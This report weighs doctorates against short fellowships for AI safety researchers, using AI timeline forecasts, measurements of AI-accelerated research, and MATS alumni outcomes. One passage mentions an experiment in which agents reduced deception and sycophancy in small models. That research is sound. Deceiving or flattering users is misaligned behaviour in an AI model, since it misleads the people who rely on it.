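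### Fellowships at Anthropic, OpenAI and Constellation

AI companies have started similar programmes, but timelines are much less prominent in the reasons they give. Anthropic's fellowship began in March 2025 as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people. Anthropic had found that it could make faster progress on its safety priorities by supporting technically skilled people in their first safety projects, whatever their previous experience. It also wanted a larger pool of researchers and a wider range of perspectives. The pilot was mainly for mid-career professionals, most of whom would otherwise have stayed in their jobs rather than started doctorates.

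The fellowship has since been shortened to four months and has grown much larger, with more than 200 people taking part since early 2025. Anthropic tells applicants that they don't need a PhD, earlier work in machine learning or published papers, and that it cares much more about research ability than credentials. Neither announcement gives AI timelines as a reason for the short format. A four-month fellowship also lets a company try out more people with the same number of mentors, which would be useful however far away AGI was.

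OpenAI (2026) announced a pilot fellowship that runs from September 2026 to February 2027, a little under five months. OpenAI ranks research ability, technical judgement and execution above specific credentials, and accepts people from social science and cybersecurity as well as computing. The fellowship's stated aims are to support independent safety research and "develop the next generation of talent". The second aim suggests that OpenAI thinks there is still time to train people.

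Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley that hosts many safety organisations, comes closest to an argument from speed. It tells applicants to its *Astra Fellowship* that preparing for AI's risks is critical because AI is advancing "at unprecedented speed". When it advertised a strategy and governance stream for September 2026, it added that the safety community should have people ready to respond to problems with exceptional speed. This is an argument for having people who can act quickly, but not necessarily for training them quickly, since someone with ten years of experience may respond to a crisis faster than someone with five months.

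| Fellowship | Length | Pay | Entry requirements | Number of fellows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, winter 2027 | 12 weeks, then 6 or 12 months for most | $1,600 a week at first, plus housing | Aged 18 or over, any background | 120 in summer 2026 |
| Anthropic | 4 months | $3,850 a week in mid-2026 | No doctorate, machine-learning experience or papers needed | More than 200 since early 2025 |
| OpenAI | Just under 5 months | Monthly stipend, amount not stated | Ability above credentials | Not stated |
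| Constellation's Astra | 5 months | $8,400 a month | No safety experience needed, except for the strategy stream | Not stated |

Pay could explain much of these programmes' appeal. Anthropic offered fellows in Britain £2,310 a week in 2026, so a fellow could earn a British doctoral student's minimum yearly stipend in under ten weeks. MATS pays less. In 2023 it kept its grants well below what its median fellow could get from an industry internship, to discourage people who weren't motivated by safety, but the grants were still substantially higher than comparable academic salaries.

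Constellation's case for the strategy stream also contains some evidence that fast routes don't train people well enough. The organisations it hosts look for strategic thinking and the ability to take charge of a problem, but Constellation reports that even candidates from established safety programmes often lack these skills at the level full-time jobs require. Constellation has an interest in advertising a gap that its own fellowship can fill, but Kidd gives a similar account of hiring.

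Its solution is another short programme, with MATS alumni listed among the intended applicants. Someone who did MATS with an extension and then Astra would spend about 14 to 20 months as a fellow. That is still quicker than a doctorate, but a three-month fellowship is often only the first stage of the fast route.

### Hiring people without doctorates

Companies use fellowships to find permanent employees. Over 35% of Anthropic's past fellows later joined it to work full time on safety, so a person without a doctorate can get into the pool from which it hires. But a company that ignores degrees when it picks fellows for four months may still care about them when it fills permanent jobs, and the percentage doesn't show how many of the fellows Anthropic hired already had doctorates. Constellation names Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models,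 among the employers of its first Astra fellows, but it is also unclear how many of those fellows already had doctorates.

A company willing to hire an engineer without a degree may still want a long research record from someone who will set its agenda. A doctorate is a common way to build that record, even if the company doesn't require one.

Anthropic's wider recruitment suggests that its relaxed attitude to degrees doesn't come from a special worry about how long safety training takes. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program*, a careers notice for engineering students, gives the same rule for cohorts starting in January 2027. Applicants must be strong Python programmers but don't need a PhD, machine-learning experience or papers. The tracks include reinforcement learning and the performance of machine-learning systems as well as safety. An employer with no view about when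 AGI will arrive could adopt this rule for every track because it thinks programming tests and past projects predict performance better than degrees do.

In January 2026, Kidd explained that to get hired in AI safety, applicants need strong technical skills, a piece of research with their name on it and references from people whom employers trust. He didn't mention timelines. A good doctorate can provide all three, usually after a few years, and a fellowship is meant to provide them within months.

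He also thought young people had an advantage with the newest AI tools, because nobody has had long to learn them. Some companies now let candidates use AI in coding interviews, because the job involves using it constantly. This makes recent practice more valuable relative to long training. But the reason is that the tools change quickly, which would still be true if transformative AI were decades away.

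Kidd described a labour market with plenty of money and too few people who meet the standard. Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling each year, and FAR.AI, a safety non-profit, was doubling. A team growing that fast can't wait for its next recruits to finish doctorates, whatever its managers believe about AGI. Those beliefs may still matter indirectly, because a company that expects AGI soon has more reason to expand its safety team quickly.

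Despite this growth, Kidd said that many people learn some new skills and still can't get hired, because managers already have too many people to supervise. Managers at OpenAI had 10 to 20 direct reports, and he believed one person on Anthropic's alignment science team had 18. A new employee has to be good enough to justify the extra supervision, and preferably able to lead others soon. He expected demand to shift further towards managers with research experience over the next year or two, as AI tools take over more of the programming.

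## How the forecasts compare with what happened

Between 2016 and 2024, much of the debate about whether AI timelines should influence people's choice of training relied on the same few forecasts. Enough time has passed to check some of them. The comparison is difficult because the forecasters were predicting different kinds of AI, so their dates can be decades apart even when they agree about how fast AI is improving.

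### What people expected

Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, set out its view in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which gave at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. Besides comparing transformative AI with the industrial revolution, he defined it in more detail. AI would qualify, for example, if it could do most of the world's full-time jobs for about what it costs to employ people, or if it could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that transforms the world.

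Karnofsky gave little weight to surveys, because he thought researchers had mostly answered them with little reflection. He relied more on long discussions with three fairly junior researchers who were his friends, including Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. In January 2025, Amodei said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. The period he forecast ends in about a year.

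Ajeya Cotra made a much more detailed forecast for Open Philanthropy in 2020. She estimated how much computing power it would take to train a model as big as a human brain to do the hardest things people do, and when someone would be able to pay for it. In a 2021 AXRP podcast interview, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she counted AI as transformative if it made the economy grow ten times faster. The economy would then double every two and a half years, growing about 32% a year.

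Cotra shortened her timelines considerably in 2022, as she explained in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*. This was partly because she had lowered her threshold for how capable AI needed to be. She now thought it would be enough for AI to do most of the work in machine-learning research, since that would soon produce AI that could do the rest.

Two of the forecasts come from Metaculus. Lawsen used one from early 2023 to work out how much would be lost by a six-year delay, but he called the event AGI without listing the criteria. In 2024, Kidd cited the other, which was for a system that can assemble a model car, among other things. Its median date was four years later than the first forecast's. The two questions were probably different, so the later date doesn't show that forecasters had become more sceptical.

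Academic researchers gave later dates. Grace and colleagues surveyed thousands of people who had presented work at leading AI conferences and asked when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The question includes physical work, so the answer depends on the last task machines learn. Forethought notes that the 80% ranges of the combined forecasts run from years to centuries.

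| Forecast | What had to arrive | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2016 | AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did | At least 10% by 2036 |
| Cotra, 2020 | AI that makes the economy grow ten times faster | 15% by 2036, 50% by 2050 |
| Cotra, 2022 | AI that does most machine-learning research | 10% by 2026, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 |
| Metaculus, early 2023 | AGI | 50% by July 2027 |
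| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply | 50% by 2047 |
| Metaculus, cited by Kidd in 2024 | AGI that can also assemble a model car | 50% by September 2031 |

Estimates of the chance of transformative AI by 2036 are the easiest to compare. They rose from at least 10% in 2016 to 15% in 2020 and 35% in 2022, although part of the last rise comes from Cotra using a lower bar for what counts as transformative. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that the assumptions in her 2020 report mostly held up better than its critics' did, but that a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible. So a forecaster can understand AI progress well and still be wrong about the date by a decade or more.

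Some forecasts have also moved later. Daniel Kokotajlo's median was 2030 in early 2026. It had once been 2027, though for a slightly different milestone, AI that could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) gave a lower probability to very short timelines after OpenAI released GPT-5. It extrapolated the trend in how long a task AI could handle, and estimated that AI would handle month-long tasks at 80% reliability in about four years, or around 2029. It suggested that AI research might start to speed up substantially at around that point.

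The speed-up seems to have come earlier than that.

### What AI could do by late 2026

The best evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

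The main measurement uses an index of benchmark scores for Anthropic's models. METR estimates that the index is now rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR thinks AI is responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

These figures are uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give results from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that the estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence is about tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR weighed it.

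Cotra, who now works at METR but didn't work on the assessment, argued that researchers must have sped up by far more than a factor of two. Her reasoning in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) goes like this:

1. AI improves through better methods and through more computing power for training. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. She widened this to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty.
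2. Better methods need both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that speed-up, which is 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the figure today is probably higher, maybe about 10 times.

The first step follows because the two growth rates add. If methods used to improve at rate m and computing power still grows at rate c, doubling the total rate requires methods to improve at 2m + c, which is 2 + c/m times their old rate. That ratio is 2.5 if computing power grew half as fast as methods improved, and 3 if the two rates were equal.

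Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which fits, but such self-reports aren't very reliable. In a METR trial, early-2025 models slowed experienced programmers down, though the programmers believed they had worked faster. Later models seem to speed developers up, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). The square in the second step also depends on a very simple model. If labour matters more than experiments, the speed-up needed is smaller.

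Cotra wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) put progress several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Both were responding to a single estimate with a wide range. Anyone who assumed a short half-life before November should probably shorten it further, but how much depends on whether research will soon hit a bottleneck. METR saw no obvious bottleneck for the next year.

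OpenAI's figures cover individual tasks. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of the research tasks that staff gave them and that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. This rate varied by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but failed at 75% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

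The 46% covers only tasks that researchers chose to delegate. They presumably kept back many tasks they thought the agents would get wrong, so the share for all research tasks of that length is probably lower. But people tend to delegate harder work as the tools improve, so the rise from 23% may understate the progress.

In 2025, OpenAI forecast that AI would be able to do research at the level of an intern by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028, The Information reported. OpenAI said in September that it had reached the first goal. But according to Fortune (2026), more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention, and people decided which ideas and results to pursue.

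By the summer of 2026, AI had also disproved Paul Erdős's famous geometry conjecture about how many pairs in a set of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Ord told Wiblin he was impressed because the disproof linked two areas of mathematics that nobody had known were related.

AI progress has been fast by almost any standard, but transformative AI in Karnofsky's sense or Cotra's original one hasn't arrived. No large economy is growing at 32% a year, and AI hasn't taken over most of the world's jobs. Cotra's lower bar from 2022 is much closer. It required AI to speed up AI research many times over, but the pace of Anthropic's overall progress has only roughly doubled.

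The 2023 Metaculus forecast, which implied a roughly 46% chance that AGI would arrive by the end of 2026, is harder to score. Ord mentioned a February 2026 *Nature* article that argued current AI should already count as AGI, and although he set the bar higher, he agreed the matter was debatable. When a forecast's success depends this much on a definition, someone planning a career would do better to ask when their own work would stop being useful.

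#### Why a panel of forecasters still expects decades

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) gives dates that look hard to reconcile with all this. In April and May, the institute asked a panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good record on earlier questions) said 2047.

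The word "every" is part of the explanation, because AI could do nearly all machine-learning research and still be worse than a very good diplomat or head teacher. In his July interview with Wiblin, Ord compared a superintelligent system to an exceptionally bright graduate, who could get an entry-level job anywhere but wouldn't have the experience to run Apple. He guessed that such a system might take anywhere from six months to 20 years to reach senior-level performance, depending on the job. The panel also answered about six months before METR published its assessment.

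The panel's milestone is probably far too late to be the deadline for safety research, because AI may take over that research, or become dangerous, long before it beats the best people in every office job. If the milestone were the right deadline, timelines would hardly affect the choice of training. A half-life of 24 years leaves 87% of a researcher's expected useful time after a five-year doctorate, so even a doctorate with a completely unrelated thesis would only have to make later work 1.16 times as valuable to make up for the lost time. METR's result shows that research on well-specified problems is accelerating, but it doesn't give a date by which human researchers will have nothing left to add.

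### Whether doctorates finished too late

Fast progress in AI doesn't by itself show that long training was a mistake. Whether it was also depends on when students started, what they could have known, and how long they have had to use what they learned. The table follows four groups of students, each starting a five-year doctorate in the autumn.

| Start | Finish | Chance of AI arriving first, on forecasts from around the start | What AI could do by the finish | Time left to contribute |
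|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2023 | About 3% (Karnofsky) | Chatbots passed exams and wrote short programs | Three years so far |
| 2021 | 2026 | About 5% (Cotra) | Agents completed nearly half of the two-to-four-hour tasks OpenAI's researchers gave them | Some, but just beginning |
| 2023 | 2028 | About 13% (Cotra) or 55% (Metaculus) | OpenAI's target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028 | Unknown |
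| 2025 | 2030 | About 20% (Ord) or 50% (Kokotajlo) | Unknown | Unknown |

The percentages are approximate. The first two spread each forecast's risk evenly over the years up to 2036, which probably overstates the risk in the early years. Karnofsky's is a minimum. The 13% lies between Cotra's estimates for 2026 and 2030. The 55% comes from the forecast in Lawsen's calculation and excludes the chance that AGI had already arrived. In early 2026, a few months after those students began, Ord and Kokotajlo published the forecasts in the last row, each using his own definition.

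AI progressed quickly, but the 2018 group still finished in time to do useful work. Those in the 2021 group who have finished also did so before transformative AI, though only just, and many American students who started that year won't graduate until 2027.

Nearly every forecast in the table gave the first two groups an excellent chance of finishing, so the fact that they finished is only weak evidence against short timelines or for one forecast over another. It does count against anyone who was confident in 2018 or 2021 that there was no time for a doctorate, but it has almost no bearing on the decision to skip one in 2023 or 2025.

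For the 2023 group, a student's estimated risk of finishing too late depended heavily on which forecast they read. Cotra's figures put the chance at about one in eight, while the Metaculus figures made it more likely than not. The forecasts differed partly on how quickly AI would improve and partly on what counts as AGI, and a student who saw only the two medians, 2040 and 2027, couldn't have told how much of the gap was due to each.

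#### Finishing in time and paying off

A graduate who finishes before transformative AI arrives may still have lost out compared with taking a job. Suppose, as before, that research during the doctorate is worth a fraction p of direct work, and that the doctorate multiplies later output by q. A five-year doctorate has then paid for itself after this many years of work:

T = 5(1 − p) / (q − 1)

With p = 0.5, T is two and a half years if q = 2 and five years if q = 1.5.

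| Start | Pays off if q = 2 | Pays off if q = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Early 2026 | 2028 |
| 2021 | Early 2029 | 2031 |
| 2023 | Early 2031 | 2033 |
| 2025 | Early 2033 | 2035 |

On the more modest assumption, even people who started in 2018 need two more years to make up for the work they would have done in a job. Those who started in 2021 will make it up only if AI doesn't arrive before 2031. The calculation also treats a year of work in 2019 as equal to a year in 2026. If Todd is right that early work in a small field is worth much more, a doctorate takes longer to make up for the lost work. If researchers now get ten times as much done as they used to, recent years count for more, and a well-trained person working in 2026 may catch up quickly.

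That last possibility matters more now than when people first argued about timelines. Cotra's estimate is for staff at one company who can use unreleased models, and someone at a university would probably gain less. But if AI multiplies what each researcher can do, much of a person's lifetime output may come in the few years before AI can do the research without them. Being good at research and in the right job during those years could then matter more than starting early, and a third-year student working on an unrelated topic would be in a very bad position.

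The 2021 group also saw the work change while they trained. In March 2025, when they were in their fourth year, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* reported that the best models almost always succeeded at tasks that take people less than four minutes, but succeeded less than a tenth of the time at tasks that take more than about four hours. AI agents couldn't reliably handle even fairly low-skilled computer work, such as remote executive assistance. Eighteen months later, OpenAI's agents were completing nearly half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks they received. The two sets of tasks are different, so the numbers don't measure a trend. But a student who spent those years getting faster at implementing experiments now has a much less scarce skill.

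### Which research skills AI already supplies

Two experiments from August 2026 are relevant to what newcomers should learn. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, describes the first, in which AI agents at Anthropic worked as alignment researchers. The agents tried to reduce ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They succeeded, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

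The agents' methods won in this experiment, which is evidence against the idea that people will have the ideas while AI carries them out, at least for problems of this kind. However, each failure came with a measurement, so an agent could try something, see whether the score improved and try again, faster than any human team could. Many of the most worrying problems in AI safety don't come with a score, and someone has to notice them and decide how to measure them before agents can work this way.

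The second experiment tested judgement. Baig, Joren and Benton built a benchmark called *TASTE*, in which a model sees pairs of proposals for safety research and has to pick the one that experts preferred. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing.

With 92 pairs, a score of 60% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 50% to 70%, so the best model may have been little better than a coin flip. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and a third, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it. The sample is too small to show that models are getting worse at judging research, but the results do suggest that AI's recent progress on other research tasks hasn't obviously carried over to this skill.

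A score of 77% isn't very high. The benchmark measures agreement with experts, who often disagree with each other and may be wrong about which project would reduce risk. If they share a mistaken view of the field, a model could lose points for a correct answer. Finding out whether the experts were right would take years of following up proposals.

Ord made a similar distinction when he discussed the disproof of Erdős's conjecture. There are infinitely many true statements to prove, and he doubted that AI could tell which were interesting or invent a new theory, as Claude Shannon did with information theory. The disproof doesn't test this, because Erdős had already decided that the question was worth asking.

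#### What this means for training

This suggests that newcomers should learn to judge research and leave the execution to AI. That seems to favour long training, because Gleave and colleagues think judgement takes about five years to develop. A short fellowship that mainly teaches someone to run experiments on a mentor's idea prepares them for work that AI is quickly getting better at.

A doctorate often begins in the same way, though. The experiments in *TASTE* are evidence about which skill is scarce, but not about where people acquire it, and they don't show that people with doctorates judge proposals better than people with the same number of years in a job.

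It's also unclear whether people can learn to judge without doing the work. Ord pointed out that a researcher who delegates a four-hour task misses the understanding they would have gained from doing it. If judgement comes from watching your own ideas fail, students who hand their experiments to agents may get more results but learn less from each. Agents could also speed up learning. If they can test an idea in two weeks instead of six months, a student will see many more ideas fail in a year, and five years of training might shrink to two or three. That would weaken the case for a doctorate, though judgement would matter just as much.

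Learning some execution is still useful because someone who has never run an experiment may not notice when an agent has run one badly. Ord found frontier models about as useful as a good university researcher chatting about an unfamiliar subject, but expected at least one blatant error in every hour of conversation, plus others that only a specialist would catch.

The bigger uncertainty is how long people will keep their advantage. A student who enters a four-year British doctorate in 2027 to develop research judgement will finish in 2031. The training will be worthwhile only if models still have worse judgement than experts by then, or if people still want a human to make the final decision. Models made no visible progress on *TASTE* between August and November, but three months is a short time, and Chen and colleagues' agents were already doing more than execution on problems where success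 was measurable. If researchers find a reliable way to score proposals, they could train models on that too.

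## What surveys of fellows and employers show

The later work of former fellows should show whether short fellowships teach people enough to do useful research. MATS has published more about its fellows' later work than most programmes have. It has also asked employers whom they want to hire, and their answers suggest which skills a few months of training can't supply.

### The 2024 survey of MATS alumni

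In early and mid-2024, MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programmes, which ran between winter 2021–22 and summer 2023. Seventy-two alumni (46%) responded. Of these, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. Just over half had applied for a job and got past the first interview, and 64% of those who gave details had accepted an offer.

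Of the respondents, 68% had published alignment research during or since the programme. This was a fairly low bar, because the most common type of publication (45%) was a post on LessWrong, a discussion forum that anyone can join. MATS reports that 78% of respondents thought their publication "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have happened without the programme. Since only 68% had published, this must mean 78% of those who had, or about 53% of all respondents.

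In the same survey, 10% of respondents said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. These gains are useful but small. In the constant-risk model with a half-life of five years, finishing a paper six months sooner makes it about 7% more likely to be published before transformative AI arrives.

A fifth of the respondents already had doctorates, and 40% had master's degrees. Others were in the middle of a doctorate. One had gone back to Imperial College to turn an idea from MATS into a thesis project, and another was in the first year of graduate school at Oxford, continuing research that began at MATS. The headline figures therefore combine people with short and long training, so we can't use them to judge how well a fellowship works for someone who never gets a doctorate.

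A few people thought doing MATS had downsides for them. A former machine-learning engineer would plausibly have become a better engineer by staying in their old job, and a doctoral student said that leaving to do unrelated work had slightly harmed their relationship with their supervisor.

### The people who didn't answer

People whose careers went well are probably more willing to fill in a survey about the programme that helped them. Suppose that none of the 54% who didn't answer had published anything. The true share of alumni with a publication would then be:

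0.68 × 0.46 ≈ 31%

If all of them had published, it would be 85%. We can't tell from the survey where in this range the true figure lies. By the same reasoning, the share of alumni who had published something and gave MATS at least possible credit for it could be as low as 24%.

The 31% is probably too pessimistic, judging by MATS's list of its fellows' papers, which doesn't depend on survey responses. The table uses counts from MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, part of a May 2026 analysis. It separates fellows who left after the main programme from those who stayed for an extension.

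| Programme | Published, main programme only | Published, with extension |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth (winter 2023–24) | 14 of 26 (54%) | 19 of 25 (76%) |
| Sixth (summer 2024) | 26 of 42 (62%) | 31 of 33 (94%) |
| Seventh (winter 2024–25) | 19 of 27 (70%) | 37 of 46 (80%) |
| Eighth (summer 2025) | 10 of 21 (48%) | 47 of 75 (63%) |

In the first three rows, 146 of 199 fellows (73%) had at least one paper. The eighth group had had less time to produce one. The list may be incomplete. It has 25 people under the fifth programme's extension, but 36 took part. Some of the other 11 may appear under later programmes.

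Fellows who stayed longer published more in every row. Across the first three rows, 84% of fellows with an extension published, compared with 62% of those without. Some of this gap is due to selection, because fellows needed their mentor's endorsement and a good research plan to get an extension. But extension fellows generally told MATS that after ten weeks they had only just begun to build momentum and were far from having publishable results. Three months seems too short for many people to finish one piece of research, let alone learn which research is worth doing.

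### Where fellows went next

When it advertised its summer 2026 programme, MATS said that 80% of alumni who had finished before 2025 were working directly in AI safety or security. MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* gives the newest figure, 75% of alumni, out of 631 people who have taken part since late 2021. The drop doesn't necessarily mean the programme got worse, because the newer figure isn't limited to people who finished before 2025. MATS said in 2024 that it was looking up where each former fellow worked, so these percentages may be less affected by non-response than the survey was.

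The 80% figure uses a broad definition of working in the field. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that it includes independent researchers who live on grants, so a fellow can count as a success before any employer has decided to hire them.

A smaller follow-up gives a less rosy picture. MATS contacted the 36 people in its April–July 2024 extension about five months after it ended, and 18 took part:

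- Six were doing independent research.
- Four were doing a doctorate.
- Three had no job.

Most extension fellows had hoped to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to do this and succeeded. One person did join such a company, in a technical job outside safety. Mentors had nevertheless been enthusiastic about the winter cohort these fellows came from. When MATS asked how strongly they believed a fellow should receive support to continue, their average rating was 8.1 out of 10.

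Four out of 18 fellows were starting or returning to a doctorate, which is the closest these studies come to measuring how often fellows go on to academic training. The figure doesn't separate the two groups, so we can't tell how many chose a doctorate after trying the short route. The sample is also so small that the 95% confidence interval around this 22% runs from about 6% to 48%. Near the end of the extension, at least 60% of the 16 fellows who completed another survey were unsure about their direction, and one choice they mentioned was between a doctorate and an industrial laboratory.

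Other programmes have published less. AI Safety Camp puts newcomers into project teams with a mentor for a few weeks. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* combined a survey with tracking of participants and estimated that 5–10% plausibly become AI safety researchers. The camp commissioned the assessment, and Arb Research disclosed that two of its own directors had attended the camp, which makes the modest result more believable. The gap between 5–10% and MATS's 75% doesn't measure how much better MATS trains people, because MATS is longer, chooses its fellows from a much stronger pool, and counts anyone now working in the field, including people who already worked in it when they applied.

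### What would have happened without the fellowship

MATS (2026) had roughly 2,200 applicants for its summer 2026 programme and made offers to about 120, or about 5%. Kidd put the acceptance rate in an earlier round at around 7%, counting only people who got as far as applying to a particular mentor. Anyone who can get in at these rates has a good chance of doing well elsewhere.

MATS is open about how much it relies on selection. Its staff write in *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024) that it usually takes years to develop the skills to contribute meaningfully, whereas the MATS research phase lasted ten weeks. They found it more reliable to pick people who were already "90 percent of the way there" than to train even a very fast learner from scratch. This seriously weakens any argument that cites MATS's results as proof that ten weeks can replace five years, because by MATS's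 own account most of the training happened before the fellows arrived, and for some of them it happened in a doctorate.

Some fellows would also have worked on alignment anyway. MATS asked its winter 2023–24 cohort what they might have done that winter instead, allowing several answers. The most common answer was independent alignment research without a mentor, at 24%. In addition, 13% said they might have done such research with a mentor, and 21% said they might have worked at a technology company on something other than alignment. These answers cover only one winter, and someone who would have spent it at a technology company might still have entered the field a year later.

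Three in ten respondents to the 2024 alumni survey would have done MATS without a stipend. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, an audit posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats this as possibly the survey's most significant finding. It reflects well on MATS, but such motivated people are more likely than most to have found another way into the field. The audit also criticises MATS for combining "possibly" and "probably" answers. Someone who ticks "possibly" may think there was a 20% chance that the paper wouldn't have existed, which is very different from 80%.

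In its 2025 alumni survey, MATS counted the kinds of help that fellows said they got from the program. Better research or technical skills came up 32 times, a stronger CV 30 times, professional connections 24 times and a mentor's reference 21 times. The survey had 123 respondents, mainly engaged and successful alumni. Skills are worth having even if everybody acquires them, but a CV or a reference may only decide which of several good candidates gets a job that someone would have filled anyway. In that case, the fellow is right to credit MATS for the job, even though the field has gained much less than the fellow has.

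Nobody seems to have followed up a comparison group. Chris Clay assembled more than 600 profiles of alumni from nine fellowships, and in January 2024 publicly asked others to work out what proportion would have entered the field without a fellowship. As far as the audit's author could tell, nobody had. A reply under *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now* suggested tracking the outcomes of several training programmes over time. That would be useful, but the programmes choose different people, so it wouldn't separate the effect of training from the effect of selection.

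MATS could better estimate what its fellowship adds by using records it already has. In summer 2026 it put about 63 applicants on a waiting list. Applicants just above and just below the cut-off are probably quite similar, because the selection process is noisy. According to MATS, application data explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows in three earlier cohorts. Scores on a coding test helped predict who got in but had no correlation with those ratings, although this may be partly because nearly everyone admitted had scored well. If MATS followed up with applicants on both sides of the cut-off after three years, the difference in their outcomes would be a fair estimate of what the fellowship adds for people near the cut-off.

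Even that study wouldn't compare a fellowship with a doctorate. Comparing them would require following people who had offers of both, at least until the doctoral students graduated.

### Grants for study and independent research

Many fellows have relied on grants after their programme ended, and funders have also paid other people to study or do research independently. Evidence about the results is mostly anecdotal. In one online discussion about whether funders should give money freely to promising young people, a former MATS fellow replied that funders had already tried this many times, through grants for self-study and career changes. The fellow added that many people in their cohort had also received money to continue their research after MATS, and that this seemed to have produced relatively little.

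The fellow had no statistics, had personally benefited from such grants, and wanted funders to make more grants of some kinds. Part of the complaint was that the grants hadn't yet produced research that changed the field, but few doctorates do that either. The complaint is therefore weak evidence that the grants were a mistake, and somewhat better evidence that paying someone for a few months after a short fellowship doesn't reliably turn them into a research lead.

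The person who started the discussion argued that by the time talented friends had good enough CVs to win grants easily, it would be too late to shape AGI. But the same person expected a grant to an 18-year-old to take at least four years to produce results, which is as long as a British doctorate. Another participant thought funders had never properly tested the idea, and wanted them to support beginners for at least two years and demand less output. A third warned people not to leave a job for one year of funding, because changing careers usually takes longer than that.

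An employee of Open Philanthropy replied that people who took its career-transition grants knew the money was short-term. The employee guessed that most of them found paid positions within a year, though Open Philanthropy could have counted how many did. Even if the guess is right, it doesn't contradict the former fellow, since people can find jobs without having produced much research.

A grantmaker who was asked how often self-study grants succeed said there was little data on results several years out, because many of the grants were only a few years old. The grantmaker's impression was that people often moved into useful work quickly. One of the earliest grants, from 2019, gave someone $10,000 to study machine learning and AI safety before starting a doctorate.

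### The three roles employers described

In winter and spring 2024, MATS interviewed 31 people, including senior researchers, leaders of organisations, funders and policy experts, for between 30 minutes and two hours each. It promised them anonymity and published a combined account instead of individual answers. In that account, MATS sorts researchers into three types:

- **Connectors** link theory with experiments and create new research agendas.
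- **Iterators** run experiments quickly, learn from each result and choose the next one well.
- **Amplifiers** know enough about research to be useful but are best at managing people and projects.

These categories overlap with the distinction between research leads and contributors. Connectors are usually research leads, but so are iterators who have developed good judgement by running many experiments.

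| Where the person would work | Most wanted | Second |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at leading AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Safety organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers |
| Safety organisations with 10–30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

Iterators had almost always proved themselves in another field first, often as engineers in industry or academia. MATS thought that someone with proven technical ability could become an arguably useful iterator fairly quickly, given a problem and a community, which seems to favour short training. However, employers who recruited iterators from outside AI safety could still need to allow six months or more for them to learn the subject. MATS's examples of iterators include Ethan Perez and Dan Hendrycks, who both held Open Philanthropy's fellowship for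 doctoral students.

Connectors take much longer to train, and they matter most to the argument about timelines. They need to absorb several competing theories and test their own ideas in regular debates with experienced people, who have little time to spare. MATS's interviewees said that study and experiments alone weren't enough. An iterator contributes almost from the start, but a connector may produce very little during the years this takes, and may have done no useful work if AI arrives in year three.

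Few employers wanted connectors in 2024, and MATS worried that too many inexperienced people hoped to become connectors. One interviewee complained that there were plenty of "idea guys" without very good ideas. But hiring demand is a poor measure of how much the field needs connectors. Most small safety organisations began with one connector's vision and didn't need a second. The best connectors also tend to found organisations, so they create jobs for others instead of filling vacancies.

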